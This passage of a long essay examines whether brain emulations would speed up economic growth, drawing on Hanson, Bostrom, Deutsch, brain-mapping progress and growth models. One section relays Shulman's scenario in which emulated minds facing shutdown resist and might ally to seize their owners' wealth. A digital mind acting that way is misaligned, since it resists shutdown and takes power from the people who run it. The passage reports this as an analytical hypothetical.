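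That reply is reasonable as a point about human nature, but it leaves open how such workers would affect growth. The third premise has the same weakness. Even if every copy had exactly the same kind of mind as the original, a society of copies might not innovate as we do. People had the same kind of brain in 1700 and 1900, yet economic growth became much faster in between. If the same kind of mind always meant the same process of innovation, neither farming nor industry could have brought a new era. Hanson himself guesses that the changes that mattered were in how minds were connected, through trade in the farming era and through networks of scientists in the industrial era.

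The argument therefore works only if copying, saving and speeding up minds would leave the way they work together much as it is now. None of the premises establishes this. Someone who thinks that a saved and copied team is a new way of organising research can accept that emulated minds are entirely human and still reject the conclusion.

### When more of the same becomes something new

*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's three ways an intelligence could far exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any group we have today. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster or better at the things people can do. Bostrom explains quality by comparing humans with other animals. A million chimpanzees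 running at a thousand times normal speed presumably still wouldn't invent algebra.

Emulations would supply both speed and numbers from the start, and these help with different tasks. In an example from the reading group's notes, someone who needs a fact from the internet gets it ten times sooner by running ten times faster, but only a little sooner by asking ten people to search at once. Extra minds help most with work that can be divided, though they then spend some of their time communicating. According to the notes, a single fast mind could do whatever a comparable group could, except perhaps where the group draws on diverse knowledge and approaches. Copies of one person would start with much less of that diversity.

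Speeding up a biological person would have drawbacks beyond the waiting that slows any experiment. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a room, borrowed from an anime, in which time passes faster than outside. It finds surprisingly few practical uses for the room, partly because people who used it would face severe penalties. It argues that most of these drawbacks either would not apply to an emulation or could be reduced by its operators.

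On Bostrom's scheme, the argument in premises is right that merely copying and speeding up a human mind does not produce a mind of higher quality. But a growth era doesn't require one. Farming and industry came from people with ordinary human brains who lived in larger and better-connected groups. In Bostrom's terms, those were gains in humanity's collective intelligence, which he allows has already grown by very large factors. More minds of the same kind can amount to something new if they can work together in ways that smaller or slower groups could not.

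Bostrom also separates what a form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building something else. He thinks each of the three forms could eventually produce the other two, so all have the same indirect reach. If so, a large enough population of fast emulations could develop minds of higher quality. The fourth premise would then hold only until the emulations had done the necessary research, and nobody knows how long that would take.

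### Deutsch's claim that all minds are of one kind

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that no new sort of mind could be as far above us as we are above insects. He says that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising the guesses, and that every thinking being must do it in fundamentally the same way. He also argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can imitate any other. A human brain can therefore think anything that an artificial general intelligence can, subject only to limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove. He calls people who think in this way universal explainers. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, he adds that a special part of the brain for love or mathematical insight could only be more computing machinery. An artificial device that sent the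 same signals to the rest of the brain could do its job.

If Deutsch is right, every emulation adds a mind of the same kind as ours, but so does every artificial mind that can really think. Anyone who uses his claim to dismiss emulations as mere duplicates would have to dismiss those artificial minds too.

Patel objects that roughly a fifth to a quarter of American adults in a literacy survey could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asks whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, except in cases of brain damage, such a common difficulty must come from what people have learned and want to learn. Patel then points out that the IQ scores of identical twins who grew up in different families still correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that some unmeasured feature of how parents treat children might explain this.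 That is possible, but he offers no evidence.

Being able to compute something may also not be enough to understand it. A contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that as a small child he could have carried out any logical operation, but without knowing why he was doing it. Someone could likewise follow every step of a program by hand and not understand the result. Another participant points out that if there were ideas no human could think of, we could not think of them to check. Our failure to find any is therefore poor evidence that we can explain everything.

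Even if Deutsch is right about which ideas a mind could reach in principle, growth depends on how soon it reaches them. To meet Bostrom's definition of quality, a mind only has to do tasks that people can't do in practice. A calculation that would take a person a million years is such a task, even though Deutsch would count it as within human reach. The two therefore disagree less than they seem to about how fast different minds could innovate.

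Deutsch's account of history also counts against the idea that progress depends mainly on the number of minds. He thinks people had creative brains for hundreds of thousands of years while almost nothing improved, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. He accepts that a larger population helps progress, but says it has never been the biggest factor, and gives ancient Athens as an example. If he is right, a culture that encouraged criticism could start a new era with the minds we already have. The effect of adding emulations would depend greatly on whether they were free to criticise and to choose their own problems, and a billion copies selected for obedience might add little.

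### Which premises are empirical

The fourth premise and the claim that returns will diminish are empirical however they are read. The other three premises can each be read as true by definition, but the argument relies on readings that only evidence can support.

| Step in the argument | What definitions settle | What needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A new paradigm needs a new way to create or spread innovations | True if "paradigm" means a way of creating and spreading them | Whether past jumps came from spreading, creating, coordinating or sheer accumulation |
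| An emulation has the capacities of the person scanned | True at the start, if the emulation succeeds | What it could do after long study or with better tools |
| Copying adds minds of the same kind | True at the moment of copying | Whether a society of copies would work together in the old way |
| Little useful variation or recombination can take place inside an emulated brain | Nothing | How far operators could alter emulated brains or combine what they learn |
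| The speed-up lasts only until returns run down | Nothing | How quickly discoveries get harder as researchers multiply |

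## The view that emulations would be a short stage before other kinds of mind

Emulated researchers could study how to build intelligent machines that aren't models of anyone's brain. If they soon succeeded, emulations would matter mainly for making such machines arrive sooner. Someone who expects this can agree with Hanson that emulations would speed up growth, and with his critics that an emulation is only a fast human.

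On this view, someone would build an emulation that can do research and run many fast copies of it. The copies would do centuries of work on AI in a short calendar time and produce artificial minds that are cheaper or more capable than emulations. Employers would then switch to those minds.

### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts with some of the comments. "Foom" is their word for this sudden burst of improvement.

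Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" describes a race between investors. He expected dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and he doubted that the leader could get much more than a year ahead. He thought the economy would then settle into a new, faster rate of growth. People would try to expand and reorganise minds, but after the easy improvements, the rest would be very hard to find. He allowed that growth might speed up again within a few years.

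Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, asked in a comment when AI written by programmers would enter this scenario. He imagined a researcher who spends a hundred years studying the relevant work in eight hours, then splits into a million copies running at 1,000 times human speed. He asked whether this team could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. The study period implies a speed of about 110,000 times human, and the month of work equals about 83 million researcher-years. Shulman added that the team could experiment on working emulations to learn how human minds work.

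Hanson replied to Shulman that his post had assumed emulations without any other machine intelligence, and he left the combination of the two for other posts.

Yudkowsky placed emulations in "the modified-human family" and thought Hanson's scenario was "just more of the same but faster", but he also saw a route from it to AI. Hanson expected engineers to make emulations hundreds or thousands of times cheaper by trying shortcuts and checking that the emulation stayed sane. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do this without understanding the brain's software well enough to write an AI from scratch. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed. This explains well how engineers could make early savings, but once they had removed the unnecessary detail, further savings would require the kind of understanding Yudkowsky described.

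Shulman's own post, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", is about emulations that improve the software they run on. Much of the reasoning also applies to emulations that work on AI. At some point it costs a project less to run an emulated engineer than to hire a human one. From then on, the project's progress depends on how much hardware it can get, because it no longer has to find and train experts. Shulman put this as an equation:

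growth of knowledge = *h* × *e*

Here *h* is the amount of hardware and *e* is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge is the total researcher-years spent on the problem so far, and *e* rises with knowledge.

The pace of progress depends on how fast *e* rises with knowledge. If *e* rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If it rises with the square root of knowledge, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. If it rises with the square, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the growth rate rises without limit.

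Shulman concluded that adding enough hardware would turn steady progress into an explosion, but his equation doesn't quite support this. Ten times the hardware makes every doubling ten times as fast, but it doesn't change whether each doubling takes more or less time than the last. Still, a government that gave a project much of the country's computing power might get ten years of progress in one.

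Hanson objected that a firm gains no special advantage by using its own emulations for research, since it gives up the rent that other firms would pay for them. Shulman replied that the first firm with cheap emulations would get far more research for its money than anyone else, and would lose this advantage by selling the technology. They disagreed about whether one project would get far ahead of the others. AI could follow emulations just as quickly if all the projects advanced together.

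Another post by Shulman, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", describes how one kind of mind would replace another. Suppose a data centre runs millions of copies of Alice, an expert in one programming language, and a new language comes into use. Copies of Bob, who knows the new language, can now pay more for the hardware, so the owner shuts the Alices down. Shulman expected such replacements to happen repeatedly and doubted that the Alices would accept them without resistance. If they had allies among the many other emulations who expected the same fate, they might seize the owners' wealth.

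Alice and Bob are both emulations, but an artificial mind that did the same work on less hardware would outbid them. Emulations could then lose their jobs very quickly, unless they had the political or military power to prevent it.

### Why a different kind of mind might follow

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a reason why emulation would probably not be the last step. He calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, because parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. Emulation has the same limitation, because once it works, copying the brain more accurately makes the emulation more faithful to the original but not more intelligent.

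Machine learning, by contrast, is probably extendible, because if a learning program reached human level, its designers could improve the learning method or train the program for longer. Chalmers therefore thinks that going beyond human intelligence would require a method other than emulation, but that emulation could help people find one. Fast emulations might do the research, operators might alter the emulated brains, or experiments on emulations might reveal how thinking works.

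This supports the claim that something else would follow emulations, but not that it would follow within months. He uses "soon after" to mean within decades. He also identifies software as the main obstacle to AI, and fast emulations could greatly speed up software development.

However, much AI research now consists of training large systems and seeing what they can do. If a training run takes a month, an emulation at 1,000 times human speed would wait 83 subjective years for the result. The emulated researchers and their experiments would also compete for the same computers.

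Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers what this sequence would mean for safety. If emulations came first, the world would go through two transitions, from people to emulations and then from emulations to AI, and either could go badly. If AI came first, the world might face only the transition to AI. This assumes that emulations would not end the development of AI, which seems likely if AI would do the same work more cheaply.

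A note in *Superintelligence 27*, from the reading group on Bostrom's book, questions whether the transition to emulations would be slower than a transition to AI. Emulation might start working quite suddenly, since a nearly finished model of a brain may be of little use as a worker. In that case, people would have little time to adjust to emulations before the transition to AI.

### How long emulations would have

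Some people think AI would appear within hours of the first emulations. Hanson argues against them in the post where he forecasts "a long age of em". The calculation he disputes starts with a thousand average researchers who would need three centuries to reach human-level AI. A million emulations, each 100 times as good as the average researcher and running at a million times human speed, would do a hundred billion times as much research, so they would need only a tenth of a second.

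Hanson points out that an emulation's cost rises with its speed, so the million sped-up researchers would cost at least as much as a trillion emulations at human speed. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them, and by then much of the emulation era would have passed. He also doubts that copies of today's best researchers would be 100 times as productive as average. Some people publish far more than others, but young copies of them might not repeat that success in a new field.

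He adds that research has diminishing returns. Where people have measured it, progress seems to rise roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. Most innovation also doesn't come from formal research.

The reply about cost matters most. Even under the square-root rule, a hundred billion times the effort would make progress over 300,000 times as fast, so three centuries of work would take about eight hours. With a more affordable 10,000-fold increase, progress would be 100 times as fast, and the same work would take three years.

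Hanson also argues that emulations would speed up every field that doesn't depend heavily on slow physical processes. AI would arrive sooner by the calendar, but so would nearly everything else. He therefore measures the distance to AI in doublings of the economy. At the rate of progress he saw in the past, human-level AI was two to four centuries away. Three centuries is twenty doublings of 15 years each, so if emulations arrived halfway, ten would remain. Since he attributes half of an emulation economy's growth to making more emulations, those ten become twenty. At one doubling a month, they would take 20 months.

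He expects AI research to gain a little more than other fields because researchers could inspect emulated brains. But he compares this to learning to program by reading someone else's tangled machine code, and thinks it would less than double the speed of AI research relative to other fields. Slower progress in computer hardware might cancel the gain.

This is a good reason to reject an emulation era of a few hours, but the forecast of twenty doublings depends heavily on AI being centuries away, and progress in machine learning since then has made that estimate look far too long. If emulations arrived when AI was only 15 years away at the ordinary pace of progress, the same method would give two doublings, or two months. The human growth eras in Hanson's series each lasted at least seven doublings, so two would look more like the start of an AI era than an era of emulations.

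How many years the stage lasts also depends on how fast the economy grows. If the economy doubled every year, a rate that some of the more careful estimates support, twenty doublings would take twenty years.

Hanson's own estimate of a year or two is shorter. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint* he adds that typical emulations might experience millennia in that time. In the Q&A for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he says he doesn't know what would come next.

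An era of emulations would be short in calendar time, and other kinds of mind might end it, but growth would not necessarily return to its old rate.

### How close brain emulation is

All of this assumes that emulations come before capable AI. Hanson assumed this in *The Age of Em*, but recent evidence on brain mapping counts against it.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field at length. Maximilian Schons, who led that project, gives his own forecasts in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay for Asimov Press. He writes that an emulation needs both a complete map of the wiring and recordings of what the neurons do in a living brain. So far, researchers have mapped the complete wiring of ten worms and two fruit flies.

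| Brain | Neurons | What researchers have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete wiring maps; recordings of about half the neurons for a few minutes |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete wiring maps; a model that reproduces parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Wiring and activity data from a cubic millimetre, with checking unfinished; models of small regions |
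| Human | about 86 billion | A coarse simulation with mostly guessed wiring |

The fly model, which a Berkeley group published in 2024, uses the real wiring diagram. When the group simulated the taste of sugar, activity spread through the network roughly as it does in a living fly. But they had to silence most of the virtual brain to stop it interfering, and the model didn't learn, fly or socialise.

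Also in 2024, a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of normal speed. The group inferred the wiring from a brain scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells. The simulation shows that computers can handle that many simple neurons, but it is not a model of anyone's mind.

Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. The first worm map, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Most of the money pays people to check the computer's tracing of each nerve fibre. Checking takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At 40 hours per neuron, checking a whole mouse brain would take more than a million working years.

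In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a full map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and roughly $100 million might be enough, though elsewhere in the essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. He relies on advances that let researchers swell brain tissue until its finest parts are visible under ordinary microscopes, label each neuron with its own combination of colours, and use a Google program that cuts human checking by a factor of about 80.

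Recording neural activity is much further behind. The best optical methods follow about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would produce about 700 times as much data for a mouse brain and about 860,000 times as much for a human brain. Nobody knows how to do this through the depth of a mammal's brain. Schons expects researchers to infer much of the activity from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue, but calls that approach speculative.

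Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human emulation could easily take another 20 to 50 years. He also extrapolates a price of about $100 billion for the first human wiring map alone, which is more than he budgets for the whole emulation, so he must be assuming that costs will keep falling.

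He expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains instead of preserving one person's memories. This could weaken the economic case for emulations. The lawyer in Hanson's example is valuable to copy because she already knows the law. A generic emulation might need schooling first, although its owner would have to educate it only once before making copies.

### The virtual fly of 2026

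In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems appeared to announce a much bigger step, the first full emulation of a fruit fly's brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, connected to a simulated fly body that performed several behaviours. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, says Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the claim.

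Eon Systems was more careful in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), where it describes the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress" and credits earlier models by other groups. Andregg admits in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that his team couldn't trace the neurons that drive the muscles, because nobody had scanned that fly's body. The team instead connected the brain model to the body using what it knew about how the brain signals different movements. The virtual fly flaps its wings on the ground but cannot fly.

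*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that neuroscientists asked how the model could control a body without the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Some accused Eon of misleading the public. In *The digital sphinx*, a paper aimed at Eon's claim, researchers built a model of a brain and body on deliberately absurd biological assumptions. According to a review in the journal eLife, they trained the model by rewarding it for the right movements, and it also moved convincingly.

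The rebuttal effectively shows that lifelike movement is weak evidence of a faithful copy. Many different controllers can make a body model walk if it has enough adjustable parts. A human emulation would face a harder test, since an employer could see whether it did the job, but no current project is anywhere near that point.

### What experts expect to come first

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 researchers and forecasters about computer systems capable of subjective experience (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that such a system would exist by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. These figures cover every kind of conscious computer system, so they aren't forecasts for emulation.

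Respondents gave a median chance of 50 per cent that the first one would be a machine-learning system and 15 per cent that it would be a brain simulation, which could be of an animal. They gave a 20 per cent chance that no such system would ever exist. Several said that whole-brain emulation would come late if at all, perhaps after AI had matched people at most work.

The survey was about consciousness, but a new growth era would depend on what the minds could do. Brain simulation probably did better in the survey than it would have if the question had been which approach would first produce a capable worker. Respondents thought brain simulations more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of experience at all, but a machine-learning system could do research without being conscious. Caviola and Saad warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important were probably overrepresented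 among respondents.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes an older poll in which Bostrom and Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let people choose more than one. Among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 per cent chose whole-brain emulation, compared with 0 per cent of a group of the most cited AI researchers.

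The evidence suggests that capable AI is more likely to come before emulation. Even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is more than twenty years away, and his pessimistic one is near the end of the century. Emulation could still come first if AI stopped improving before it could do most human work.

### If capable AI comes first

If AI comes first, emulated researchers won't be needed to invent it. Employers will already have AI workers they can copy, so the labour shortage that makes emulations valuable in Hanson's account may have disappeared.

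Emulations would also have to compete with AI on price. Schons estimates that a human-scale simulation using the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 of today's graphics processors. If each cost $2 an hour to rent, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, and adding the detail that a working mind may require would cost more. Better hardware would lower the price of running emulations, but it would also lower the price of running AI.

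AI might still bring about emulation. Some of the experts in the 2025 survey expect it to speed up the work, and the Google program that traces neurons is an early example. Schons doubts that such gains will add up to very fast progress. Chemistry limits how quickly brain tissue can be prepared, and the work has dozens of steps that must happen in order. Even if AI made all the computing instantaneous, researchers would still have to obtain, preserve and image the brains.

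These obstacles might delay emulation by years even with very capable AI, but they seem unlikely to rule it out. People might still want emulations for medical research, to preserve particular minds, or to let human minds keep up with artificial ones.

Brain research could also contribute to AI before anyone completed an emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that engineers might copy only a few key ideas from the brain and build a machine that thinks quite unlike a person. The effort to create emulations would then have helped start a new growth era, even though emulations played no part in it.

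## Whether more researchers raise the growth rate or only the level of technology

Emulations would add many researchers at once, which would presumably speed up discovery. Whether discovery stayed fast would depend on how quickly discoveries become harder to make and on whether the economy kept adding researchers. Growth economists have a standard equation for this, and it reduces much of the disagreement over a "temporary" speed-up to the sizes of two numbers.

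### The idea production function

The equation gives the yearly improvement in technology:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

*A* is the level of technology, which economists usually measure as output per combined unit of labour and capital, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* (delta) is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the year's progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them gives only about 1.4 times as much progress, because some of them make the same discoveries. The exponent *φ* (phi) describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. It is above zero if past ideas mostly make new ones easier to find, by serving as tools, and below zero if they mostly make new ones harder to find, because people have already found the easy ones.

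Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *g*:

*g* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* / *A*^(1−*φ*)

This rate stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, the top grows at *λn* and the bottom at (1−*φ*)*g*. Setting these equal gives

*g* = *λn* / (1−*φ*)

In some growth models, the long-run growth rate of technology depends on how fast the number of researchers grows rather than on how many there are. A world with a billion researchers would have better technology than a world with a million, but both would improve it equally fast in the long run if their numbers of researchers grew at the same percentage rate. Economists call these models semi-endogenous because research produces the growth but population growth sets its long-run pace. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a recent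 model of this type, in which more saving or research spending raises output, but sustained growth depends on population growth and on how hard ideas are to produce.

The result would be very different if *φ* were exactly 1, as the economist Paul Romer assumed in 1990. Each discovery would then help the next just enough to make the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers, so a thousand times as many researchers would make technology grow a thousand times as fast for ever. In *Human Capital and Innovation*, a lecture for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Benjamin Jones (2022) explains why economists moved away from this assumption. In 1995 another economist, Charles Jones, showed that research effort had kept rising while growth had stayed about constant, which fits a *φ* below 1.

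Benjamin Jones describes two reasons why ideas might get harder to find. One is "fishing out", which means that if researchers keep drawing from the same pool of possible ideas, it gets harder to beat the best one so far. The other is his own theory of a burden of knowledge, in which each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. Inventors now get their first patent later, specialise more narrowly, and work more in teams. Physics was an exception in the early twentieth century, when quantum mechanics replaced much of the older foundation and physicists began to finish their doctorates and do their best work younger.

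Fishing out would affect emulations as much as human researchers. The burden of knowledge might be lighter for them, since an owner could train one emulation and copy it, while each human generation has to learn from scratch. *φ* might therefore be higher for emulated researchers than for people. But copying would not broaden a specialist's expertise, and each copy would still have to learn about later discoveries.

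### How fast ideas get harder to find

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, its results put *λ*/(1−*φ*) at about 0.32, according to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments. If *λ* is 1, then 1−*φ* is 1 divided by 0.32, or about 3.1, and *φ* is about −2.1.

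This is a steep decline in what each researcher achieves. Once technology has doubled, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times as many researchers. Growth can still continue, as the title of the essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* indicates. If the number of researchers grows by 3.1 per cent a year, technology grows by 1 per cent a year indefinitely.

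The estimate is stated more precisely than the evidence supports. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, does not recommend the shortcut that Bloom and colleagues used to calculate how fast returns diminish, because the shortcut relies on an approximation that doesn't always hold. The survey does judge the results good in their particular cases. The data also come from a period of fairly steady growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research outside such conditions as an unsolved problem, and a sudden thousandfold rise in researchers would be extremely far outside them.

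Innovation may also depend on more than the number of researchers. For *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia, with the time and place of each. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries at a time produced half of the world's innovations with less than a tenth of its people. Countries of similar size and income differed greatly in how much they innovated, and Britain's innovations per person stopped rising after the Industrial Revolution without any obvious decline in its institutions. Buera and colleagues conclude that innovation is not simply a function of scale. A billion emulations might therefore achieve much more or much less than the equation predicts, depending on conditions that *L* leaves out.

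### A thousandfold increase that happens once

Suppose technology is growing by 1 per cent a year and the number of researchers by 3.1 per cent. Emulation then multiplies the researchers by 1,000 overnight, and afterwards their number goes on growing by 3.1 per cent a year. In the end, technology is higher than it would otherwise have been by a factor of

1,000^(1/3.1) ≈ 9.3

and its growth rate is back at 1 per cent. The table follows the equation through the years between.

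| Years after the increase | Technology, compared with no emulations | Growth rate of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 times | 32% a year |
| 5 | 5.0 times | 6.9% |
| 10 | 6.1 times | 3.7% |
| 22 | 7.4 times | 2.0% |
| 50 | 8.6 times | 1.3% |
| In the end | 9.3 times | 1.0% |

This is a level effect, though a very large one. At 1 per cent a year, a ninefold improvement would take more than two centuries, and the threefold gain of the first year alone would take about 110 years. Growth would stay at more than double its old rate for over two decades, so people living through it might well believe a new era had begun. In practice the surge would be slower and longer, because experiments and construction take time that the equation leaves out.

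The gain depends heavily on *λ*. If *λ* were 0.5 and *φ* the same, a thousandfold increase in researchers would raise the level of technology only about threefold. Copies of one person might have a low *λ* if they tend to have the same ideas.

The growth rate falls back in this example only because the number of researchers stops growing unusually fast. If emulations doubled in number every year, technology would double every 3.1 years for as long as that continued. Human population growth has not kept accelerating as countries have grown richer, but an economy can buy more emulations.

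### When output pays for more emulations

An economy that spends part of its output on more emulations gets more workers and more researchers, who raise output again. Whether this loop gathers speed depends on the inputs that nobody can multiply, such as land and some kinds of energy and raw materials. Let *X* stand for everything that factories can multiply, including emulations, computers and machines, and let *s* be the share of income that goes to the owners of the other inputs. A simple model of production is then

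output = *A* × *X*^(1−*s*)

Doubling *X* without any new ideas multiplies output by 2^(1−*s*), which is less than double because the extra workers and machines have to share the same land. But the doubling also includes the researchers, and with Bloom and colleagues' estimate, twice as many researchers eventually raise technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or 1.25. The two effects together multiply output by

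2^(1 − *s* + 0.32)

If *s* is below 0.32, output more than doubles. There is then more output for each unit of *X*, so the next doubling of *X* takes less time than the last. If *s* is above 0.32, output less than doubles and each doubling takes longer. In general, growth accelerates if

*s* < *λ* / (1−*φ*)

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition in different notation. They find that growth would accelerate even if the exponent on *X* were as low as 0.68, so the argument can hold when returns diminish quite strongly.

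| Share of income going to fixed inputs (*s*) | Output after *X* doubles once | Growth rate of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 times | Accelerates |
| 0.1 | 2.3 times | Accelerates |
| 0.23 | 2.1 times | Accelerates |
| 0.32 | 2.0 times | Stays steady |
| 0.4 | 1.9 times | Falls by a third over ten doublings |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | Falls by 60 per cent over ten doublings |

The last two rows show the long-run pattern, after any initial surge. Growth fades in both, but with a share of 0.4 it would still be two-thirds as fast after ten doublings, which is more doublings than the foraging or farming era lasted in Hanson's series. An economy slightly above the threshold could therefore go through what Hanson would count as a growth era before anyone noticed much decline.

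The row for 0.23 matches the weights in Hanson's growth model. In that model, replacing workers with machines gave no lasting increase in growth unless computers kept getting cheaper, because Hanson assumed that general technology improved by a fixed 1 per cent a year, however many emulations worked on it. If the emulations' research instead feeds back into technology at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimate, growth accelerates with the same weights, even without cheaper hardware.

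In the pattern behind Roodman's accelerating curve, higher output led to more people, until richer families began having fewer children. Emulations would make the number of minds depend on output again. Growth could then be explosive without any new way of creating or spreading innovations, so even if the sceptic is right that emulations are only more of the same minds, the speed-up need not be temporary.

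The weak point is the assumption that *s* is constant. Scarce inputs tend to take a larger share of income as everything else becomes plentiful. An economy could therefore start with *s* at 0.2 and accelerate until *s* passed 0.32, then slow down. Engineers could also lower *s* by finding substitutes for the scarce inputs. We can't tell from today's national accounts which would happen in an economy thousands of times larger.

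Emulated researchers could also multiply without new hardware, by making the software that runs them more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares such gains in AI to population growth, because they let the same computers run more researchers. But if all physical inputs are fixed, *s* is 1, so growth accelerates only if *λ*/(1−*φ*) is above 1, a threshold three times as high as the one for the whole economy.

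AI research may meet this stricter condition. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of the ratio by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of the field. If machines did all the research and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. These estimates are very uncertain, and nobody can make one for emulation software until there are emulations to run.

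### Tasks that emulations cannot do

The equations so far rest on the assumption that emulations can do every part of research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied what happens when machines can do only some of it. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy explains their result with an imaginary civilisation that climbs a staircase of technology. Each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before, and the human population doubles every century, so people climb one step a century.

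If robots do all the inventing, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many of them, the next three steps take twenty years, then four, then less than one. But if robots learn each year to do 2.3 per cent of the tasks that people still do, they never do all of them. After a century people do only a tenth of the original tasks, yet progress has not accelerated.

Every task is essential, so the tasks still done by humans limit the pace. The labour available for each of them grows by 3 per cent a year, of which 0.7 points come from population growth and 2.3 from people whose previous tasks robots have taken over. At that rate the labour doubles every 23 years, which allows one step in the same time. The pace depends on how fast robots take over new tasks, not on whether they already do 1 per cent of tasks or 99 per cent.

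Clancy says brain emulation would automate many of the remaining mental tasks "in a stroke", but he still counts this as partial automation as long as people do the physical work of research and turn discoveries into useful products. If emulations took over nine-tenths of the tasks at once, people could move to the rest, and each remaining task would get ten times as much human labour. With the ratio of 0.32, technology would end up only about 2.1 times as high, however many emulations worked on the automated tasks. If they took over 99 per cent, it would end up 4.4 times as high, but in neither case would its long-run growth rate rise.

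This depends on how essential the human tasks are. If better data analysis could make up for fewer experiments, emulations that only analysed data could do nearly as much as emulations that did everything, and growth would accelerate. Clancy thinks many research tasks are bottlenecks. For emulations, the most likely bottlenecks are physical tasks, so capable robots are nearly as important to the argument as the emulations.

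Emulations could also raise the growth rate permanently without making growth accelerate. Suppose they do all the research, and their number rises with output, but factories and offices still need people, whose wages make up two-thirds of income. Human labour then takes the place of land, with a share far above 0.32, so growth can't accelerate. Unlike land, though, the human population can grow slowly. If it grows by 1 per cent a year, output growth settles at 1.9 per cent a year, instead of the 1.5 per cent that human researchers would achieve. Income per person grows nearly twice as fast, permanently. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about research that relies more on capital equipment. Faster growth pays for more equipment, which raises growth further, and the cycle ends in a higher but steady rate. Such an increase would count as a growth-rate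 effect, though it would be tiny beside the jumps to farming and industry.

### Forecasts of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as output rising by more than 30 per cent a year. They estimate that widespread automation has a roughly even chance of causing it this century. Besides the feedback through ideas, they give two arguments for explosive growth that don't depend on lasting growth in technology.

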